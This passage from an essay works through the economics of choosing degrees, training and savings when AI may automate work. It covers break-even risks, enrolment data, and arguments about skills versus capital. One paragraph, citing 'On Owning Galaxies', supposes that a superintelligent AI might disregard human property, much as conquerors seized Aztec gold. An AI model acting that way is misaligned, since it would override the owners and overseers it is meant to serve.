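The premium depends on two wages, and AI can change both. Suppose someone would earn $90,000 as a graduate and $50,000 otherwise. If AI halves the lower wage before it affects the higher one, the premium rises from $40,000 to $65,000. The premium may also grow before it ends, as pay does in several models of partial automation. Growth of 5% a year would almost cancel a 5% yearly risk of the premium ending (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1).

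A poor job market for beginners makes study cheaper, because students give up less in wages. If half of the $60,000 yearly cost is lost wages, and the student couldn't have found a job anyway, the break-even risk rises from 7.5% to about 13%. This is a reason to study during a hiring slump, unless the slump is an early sign that the premium is disappearing too.

A licence can lower h for as long as the law reserves the work for licence holders. Reducing h from 8% to 4% would raise the value of the four-year degree's premium from $209,000 to $379,000, so legal protection could add $170,000, almost as much as the premium would be worth without it.

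Students can also leave early. The first table assumes that they pay for all four years even if AI removes the premium in the first. If they notice at once and leave at the end of that year, the break-even risk rises to about 8.4%. For the eight-year course, it rises from 5.4% to 6.6%. In practice the signs will be ambiguous, and people find it hard to abandon something half finished. Students lose less by leaving if the course awards a useful qualification partway through.

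Finally, study has value beyond pay. Someone who loves history can still enjoy studying it when AI can write history essays. A student who would pay $50,000 in today's money for the experience alone can accept a yearly risk of about 9.4%.

### Medical training

80,000 Hours recommends skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and calls eight years in medical school "a much riskier proposition today". The premium for that training could shrink even if AI never replaces doctors, because nurses advised by AI might take over some of the doctors' work.

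Radiology still pays very well, despite old predictions of its decline. According to 80,000 Hours, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd said in a May 2026 interview with his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that US radiologists earn about $500,000 a year on average.

Very high pay can justify very long training. Suppose a radiologist studies for eight years at a cost of $60,000 a year, trains in hospitals for five years while earning no more than she would have elsewhere, and then earns $300,000 a year more until year 39. On average, she breaks even at an h of about 9%, which is higher than for the ordinary four-year degree. But at that risk, the premium has only about a 27% chance (0.91^14) of surviving until she first receives it, so nearly three quarters of such students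 would pay for eight years of study and never earn the premium.

Medicine therefore makes sense for someone who thinks the law, patients' trust and the physical work will keep h low, or who wants to be a doctor even at a much lower salary. It is a poor choice for someone attracted mainly by today's pay who expects AI to transform the profession within 15 years.

### Doctorates

People disagree about doctorates partly because they want different things from one. The strongest opposition comes from people who want to influence how governments and companies handle AI. If the most important decisions fall within the next four years, a six-year doctorate finishes too late. Many questions in AI policy are also so new that a determined newcomer can become an expert in about a year. Advice to skip a doctorate makes sense for people with that goal, but it isn't evidence that a doctorate in chemistry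 will be a bad investment.

Others argue that how well someone suits a particular doctorate matters more than any forecast. Supervisors and research groups differ enormously, and people who don't enjoy research can be miserable doing a doctorate. A doctorate is also closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school, since students produce research and many receive a stipend. Some careers require a doctorate, so a person who skips it goes into a different career rather than entering the same one six years sooner.

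They also warn against treating the middle of a forecast as a fixed date. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance that their work will still be worth doing in six years, despite AI. A doctorate that delays their career by six years would have to make it about 2.2 times as valuable (1 / 0.45) to be worth the delay. It may well do that for a talented researcher who needs the qualification. The required factor would be 1.4 if the chance were 70%, and 5 if it were 20%.

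Personal fit may matter more than the forecast, but a shorter forecast still raises the fit needed to justify a doctorate. Someone with a funded place, a good supervisor and a strong interest in the subject may have good reason to start. Someone who is unsure should first find out whether employers in the field will hire them without a doctorate.

### How students are responding

In autumn 2026, US enrolment in computing fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2%, 4.3% and 2.0% in the same three groups. Master's enrolment fell by 3.7%, but doctoral enrolment fell by only 0.5%.

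AI isn't the only cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of study and new limits on federal loans to graduate students. The public broadcaster KQED attributes an earlier fall in graduate numbers to visa restrictions and cancelled research funding. Those problems probably explain much of the wider decline reported in Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026). They explain less of the fall in computing enrolment at two-year colleges, which have few foreign students and no graduate programmes.

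Researchers disagree about whether students are leaving AI-exposed subjects in general:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | Enrolment by the risk that AI will automate graduates' jobs | Computer science and programming each down more than 10% in 2025–26, health care and engineering up about 3% on average |
| Light, June 2026 | Enrolment at 1,019 colleges by how much of the coursework AI can help with | About 1.5% lower enrolment by 2025–26 for each standard deviation of exposure |
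| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Enrolment by how many tasks in graduates' jobs AI can help with | The most exposed degrees up 8% between 2017 and 2025 |

*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Goldman analysis as the first statistically significant evidence that students are avoiding subjects at risk from AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found the opposite, largely because of engineering. They count it among the most exposed degrees, so its growth more than offsets the decline in computer science, whereas Goldman treats it as relatively safe. The starting dates also differ, and a comparison with 2017 includes several years of growth from before ChatGPT.

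In *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, Light (2026) finds a small but growing shift in the subjects students enrol in. Computer science's share of enrolment fell in 2025–26 for the first time in 20 years, but the overall mix of subjects looks much as it did before ChatGPT.

Surveys suggest a larger reaction, but with no clear direction. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing subject, and 16% of all students said they had already done so. The participants came from an opt-in online panel, so the figures may not represent students in general. Of those who switched, 26% went into social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology (Shibu, 2026, *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors*).

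Some of these students may have gained little protection. Social sciences rank just below computing in Light's measure of exposure to language models. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that students who avoid traditional computer science are choosing more applied and data-focused courses, but statistics and data science top Light's ranking. Taking a course with a different title doesn't lower h if graduates do the same kind of work.

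#### What teenagers want in return for the risk

About two thirds of teenagers in Switzerland choose an apprenticeship at around 15, so they face this decision early. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) found that searches for apprenticeships fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially in occupations that involve a lot of thinking and language.

In a later experiment, reported in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) asked 7,285 Swiss teenagers to choose between pairs of hypothetical training programmes. The programmes differed in pay, the use of AI at work, opportunities for further training and the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years. Respondents wanted about 12% more pay to accept a risk 20 percentage points higher, and would give up about 9% of pay for an occupation that offered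 further training.

The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers kept the pay differences small because larger ones had dominated answers in a pilot. The preference for further training still seems sensible. If people can easily add another qualification, less depends on their first, and they bear less of the cost of training before anyone knows which skills AI will learn.

### Returns to degrees in exposed subjects

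So far, graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI earn the most, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag. They also find that the share of young computer science graduates working in computing and mathematical jobs fell by less than one percentage point between the years before the pandemic and 2023–24. They cite research using LinkedIn profiles in which graduates from highly exposed courses earned more and found jobs faster after ChatGPT's launch.

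These figures describe people who enrolled years ago, and the job data end in 2024. The figures also can't show how long the premium will last. Higher pay can make up for a higher risk, but only if the pay is much higher. If two subjects each take four years to study and lead to a 35-year career, the one with a yearly risk of 6% needs almost twice the premium of the one with a 2% risk to be worth as much.

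If many students leave a subject, those who stay may benefit. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, builds this into a model of the US labour market. His students dislike uncertainty, so they judge a career by

expected log wage − (ρ/2) × variance

where ρ measures how much they dislike risk. When AI makes a career harder to predict, fewer people train for it and the shortage raises its expected wage. Architecture, the most uncertain path in the model, loses 4% of its employment even though AI is expected to increase demand for it. Popular safe careers become crowded, which cancels much of their advantage. After these adjustments, expected wages on every path stay within 6% of their 2022 level.

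The small size of these effects depends on Palazzo's figures for expected demand, which come from official employment projections. None of those projections allow for AI taking over whole professions. A shortage of human programmers raises pay only while firms need them, so under the general-competitor assumption the few who stayed in the subject eventually gain nothing from it. But for someone who likes computing and believes the limited-technology assumption, a year in which enrolment falls by 12% may be a good time to start.

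The value of a degree also depends on whether students learn what it certifies. Light's analysis of course outlines shows that more than half had a policy on AI by autumn 2025, up from fewer than 1% before ChatGPT. Yet the share of marks that came from essays fell by only about a tenth, so students in exposed subjects can still pass much of their coursework with AI's help. Students who do this pay the full cost of the course and may graduate without the skill that was supposed to earn the premium. Employers who can't tell them apart from other graduates may then pay less to everyone with the degree.

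## Choosing without knowing which assumption is true

A student choosing a degree can't wait until economists agree about AI. Two well-known arguments are useful here, but neither settles the choice. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argues that the best next steps are the same under both assumptions. Narayanan argues that wrongly betting on replacement would do too much harm.

### The same next steps either way

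Todd argues in the 80,000 Hours guide that partial automation will come first and raise pay for the work left to people. Someone who expects full automation wants to earn as much as possible before wages crash, and someone who doesn't expect it wants a good career. He says both should learn the skills that are about to become more valuable, so "your next steps should be the same either way".

In his interview with Qureshi, Todd said that pay will peak at different times in different jobs, so people can move to jobs where pay will fall later. He was blunter in SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, saying "there isn't really solid ground" and recommending that people move to whatever the bottleneck is at the time.

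This reasoning works well for steps that bring quick benefits. An accountant who spends a few evenings learning to use AI agents may benefit within months, whatever happens in 2040. It works less well for long training. In the earlier example of three courses, the two-year course paid for itself nine years after enrolment and the eight-year course after 16. If AI took over all paid work in year 12, only the two-year course would have recovered its cost. The two assumptions therefore lead to different advice about long training, which is one of the largest investments most people make.

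Many of the skills 80,000 Hours recommends pay well because they take years to learn, so Todd's argument is more helpful to an electrician who could specialise in data centres than to a school-leaver who would have to start from nothing.

A second problem is that the transition could be sudden. Todd told Qureshi that once AI can do AI research, five years of progress might happen in one. Anthropic's Jack Clark puts the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. Suppose it takes two years to retrain for a new occupation. Retraining is worthwhile if it will be another eight years before AI can do the new job. But if AI can do it within 18 months of the day retraining starts, the work will be gone before the worker is ready, and savings would have been more useful than another skill.

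Todd's prediction is also about average wages, which can rise while many people's pay falls. If 40% of workers lose half their pay and the other 60% gain two thirds, the average rises by 20%. Average wages can also grow much more slowly than the economy. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) cites figures showing that output per worker in England rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, during the early Industrial Revolution, while real wages rose by only 12%. Todd advises readers to join the workers who gain. That is good advice for any one reader, but it is harder to follow for someone who can't move house or live without pay while retraining.

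Finally, the argument is about skills and doesn't settle how much to save. 80,000 Hours adds in passing that the prospect of full automation is a reason to save more, so even Todd's next steps depend slightly on which assumption is true.

### The mistake Narayanan leaves out

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan warns that people may regret wasting the best years for building skills. He doesn't account for the opposite mistake, in which someone could spend these years building skills, find that AI can do everything they learned, and own nothing when their wages disappear.

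A full comparison needs four outcomes. The losses below are invented, and a loss of zero means the person made the better choice for the world they ended up in.

| Choice | AI stays limited | AI becomes a general competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Build skills | 0 | 50 |
| Chase wealth | 30 | 0 |

If p is the chance that AI becomes a general competitor, then

expected cost of chasing wealth = 30 × (1 − p)

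expected cost of building skills = 50 × p

The two choices are equally good when p = 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%. Above that, chasing wealth is better. Narayanan thinks p is low for the foreseeable future, so his conclusion makes sense for him. But his argument about regret supports only the figure of 30, so it can't persuade someone who thinks p is 60%.

The answer depends heavily on the invented costs:

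| Cost of chasing wealth if AI stays limited | Cost of building skills if AI becomes a general competitor | Chance above which wealth is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 30 | 150 | 17% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 90 | 50 | 64% |

The first cost might be 10 for an engineer whose highly paid job also teaches her a lot, and 90 for a doctor who would struggle to return to medicine after years away. The second might be 10 if governments supported everyone generously, and 150 if people without capital stayed poor permanently. Two people with the same forecast for AI can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

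The first table also assumes that people who chase wealth get it. If only one in five succeeds, chasing wealth avoids an average loss of 10 points instead of 50, and the break-even chance rises from 37.5% to 75% (30 / (30 + 10)). Most people who found a start-up or trade shares don't get rich, which is a better argument for Narayanan's advice than the one he gives.

The choice also depends on the period the forecast covers. With the original costs, Barnett's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a wage crash within 20 years favours skills, while his estimate of a two-in-three chance within 100 years favours wealth. The 20-year estimate is more relevant for most people now choosing a career.

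Few people have to choose only one path. Narayanan says he spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working, which would leave most employees time to earn and save. If losses change in proportion to effort, someone who puts 62.5% of their effort into building wealth and the rest into skills loses 18.75 in either world, instead of risking 30 with wealth alone or 50 with skills alone. The first few months of savings and the first useful skills probably help more than later ones, so a mixture could also reduce the average loss.

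### Capital as a hedge

People who build skills can also save money, which reduces their loss if those skills stop earning money. How much saving helps depends on what capital will be worth.

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argues that money will buy more after AGI than it does now, contrary to the common view that it will stop mattering. Rich people struggle to buy exceptional talent today, he says, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often care about things other than pay. After AGI, anyone who could afford the computing could run another copy of an AI star researcher. People without money would lose their wages and much of their bargaining power, and governments would have less reason to invest in citizens whose work they no longer needed. Those who were rich at that point might stay ahead permanently.

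He later wrote that many readers had missed his main point, which was that society would have less incentive to care about people. He wasn't advising readers to get rich. If he is right about society's incentives, a worker may gain more from political protection won while labour still matters than from a small portfolio of shares.

The type of capital matters too. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Patel, Trammell expects shares to benefit from full automation but calls a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to it. Houses don't help to make chips, robots or energy, and much of their value in cities comes from being near other people. Yet property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Young AI companies may gain the most, but ordinary savers usually can't buy into them during their fastest growth. Still, someone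 who owns a home outright pays no rent, which would help a lot if wages stopped.

AI shares may already be an expensive hedge against losing income to AI, because investors who expect that loss have bid up their price. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this effect, although AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline and he acknowledges some errors. In its main example, a sudden breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. But if investors see a 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year, they pay roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. A dollar spent on AI shares therefore brings half as much income as a dollar spent on other shares today, and only about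 a third more after the breakthrough (3.2 / 2 = 1.6, against 1.2).

Most people also can't save enough to replace a salary. Someone who saves $10,000 a year for ten years and earns 5% a year after inflation would have about $126,000. Withdrawing 4% of that a year would provide only about $5,000 annually. The savings could replace a salary if an AI boom multiplied them tenfold, but without such a boom they would mainly cover a temporary loss of income, lasting about three years if the person spends $40,000 a year.

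#### When everyone saves more

Saving more to get ahead is less effective when others do the same. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and richer households control more of the AI workers. In the main version of the model, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour. If every household becomes 10% richer by saving more, they all give up consumption without increasing their share of AI labour. But a household that didn't save more while the others did would end up with a smaller share.

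Maresca's model fixes the total amount of AI labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) instead lets owners invest their income in more AI labour, which earns them more income. That could make it much harder for people who start saving late to catch up.

Competition to save also pushes one-year interest rates in Maresca's model to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. This could explain why *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024) recommends large savings but also mentions long-term debt at a fixed rate. Someone with a 4% mortgage would do well if safe investments paid 12%. However, if wages fell before investments rose, borrowers could miss their payments and lose their homes.

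### Why savings might not matter

Governments could tax the owners of AI and give everyone an income. Chen argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful transfers effective. For example, if national income grew tenfold, a 20% tax that lost half its revenue to waste would still pay out as much as the whole country earns today (10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1). Governments would then have enough resources, and the obstacle would be political. People in countries without large AI companies have the most reason to worry, because their governments might have little to tax.

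Others think wealth will be so great that savings will hardly matter. Scott Alexander mocks the fear of a permanent underclass in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks most futures end either in annihilation or in plenty for everyone. Even if a few oligarchs own everything, he expects their charity to make everyone else rich, citing Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 10% of his wealth. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* asks what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replies that extra wealth might buy a longer life, and a third doubts that the rich will stay generous to distant strangers.

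Even if abundance comes, it may come too late for people who have already lost their jobs. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* expects jobs to disappear before the benefits of cheap AI reach most consumers. A year's expenses in savings could matter more during that gap than a fortune would afterwards, which is a reason to save even if great wealth turns out not to matter in the long run.

Property might also not survive. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that ownership depends on power, and that a superintelligent AI would have no more reason to respect human shareholdings than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. Alexander replies in the comments that companies currently try to train AI to serve users and obey the law. If they succeed, money could keep its value, partly because nobody would have time to replace the existing system. *How much of their original capital did the French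 nobility retain* raises the less dramatic possibility that some owners could make the law so complicated that others lose their property legally. Small savers would be easy victims because they couldn't afford the best AI lawyers.

If human ownership collapsed completely, savings would become worthless, but human skills would probably earn nothing either. This possibility is therefore a weak reason to choose skills over savings, and a stronger reason to spend some money now.

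#### Saving less for retirement

Some people who expect AGI soon conclude that they should save less for retirement, because they may not live to retire if AI goes badly and won't need the money if it goes well. One rule of thumb is to multiply normal saving by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and puts that chance at 60% would save $6,000.

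This rule treats savings as worthless in every future with transformative AI. But if wages collapsed and governments did too little, savings would be worth more than usual. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an ordinary retirement, a 30% chance that savings are useless, and a 10% chance of a world in which each dollar does four times as much good as usual. The value of a saved dollar, compared with its value in an ordinary retirement, is

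0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 1

With these numbers, the reasons to save less and to save more cancel out. If the 10% were slightly higher or lower, one side would outweigh the other, so anyone who cuts their pension contributions because of AI is relying on a precise forecast of politics as well as technology.

Being able to withdraw the money early may matter more. Many retirement accounts lock savings away until old age, which doesn't help someone whose wages collapse at 40. A worried saver could keep more in an ordinary account without saving less overall, though giving up an employer's matching contributions would rarely make sense.

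### Plans that can change

People can make better use of new evidence if they can easily change course. Todd's framework, which he explained to SuperDataScience, has three parts. Plan A is the person's best guess, plan B consists of nearby alternatives, and plan Z is what they will do if everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend. Todd finds that describing plan Z in detail often makes failure look less frightening. If no acceptable plan Z exists, plan A is too risky, and the person should first get into a better position to take risks.

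A 25-year-old paralegal's plan A might be to advise clients in employment disputes, and her plan B to write contracts for a company. If AI became good enough at legal work to ruin plan A, it would probably ruin plan B as well. A better plan B would depend on something else, such as people wanting a human mediator when they negotiate. Her plan Z could be six months' savings and her sister's spare room.

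She will find it easier to change plans if she decides in advance what would make her do so. Every six months, for instance, she could give a current AI model a typical week's work and count the mistakes she has to correct. She could also check whether experienced paralegals who change employers have to accept lower pay, which is one of the more informative signs in labour data.

Students can keep their options open too. 80,000 Hours thinks most of them should finish college, because a degree still makes it much easier to get a job, but suggests looking for ways to finish faster. It usually warns against dropping out without an offer of paid work.

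*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* proposes testing any preparation by asking whether it would be worth doing even if nothing transformative happened for 15 years. This test protects well against panic, since it rules out leaving university to gamble on AI shares. But like Narayanan's argument, it guards against only one kind of mistake. An eight-year degree taken for the salary passes easily. A second test is whether the choice would still look sensible if AI could do all paid work within ten years. Robust choices pass both tests, while a choice that passes only one is a bet on one assumption about AI.

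| Choice | Nothing transformative for 15 years | General competitor within 10 years | Robust or a bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several months' spending in accessible savings | Covers ordinary unemployment | Buys time until support arrives | Robust |
| Learning to use AI well in a current job | Useful in most office work | Useful for some years | Robust |
| Good friends and professional contacts | Help in finding work | Still valuable without work | Robust |
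| A course that pays for itself within about five years | Pays off | Probably pays off | Fairly robust |
| An eight-year degree taken mainly for the salary | Can pay very well | Loses money | Bet on limited technology |
| Leaving a good career to get rich quickly | Loses years of skill | Helps if it succeeds | Bet on a general competitor |
| Most savings in a few AI companies | Large losses if profits disappoint | Could gain a lot | Bet on those companies |
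| No retirement savings | Risks a poor old age | Depends on government support | Bet on abundance or catastrophe |

A bet can still be reasonable for someone who could recover from losing it. A 23-year-old without debts who spends three years on a failed start-up can look for a salaried job at 26, probably with some useful experience. A 45-year-old with a mortgage and two children could lose the house by doing the same, and so may need to be much more confident in their assumption about AI before trying it.
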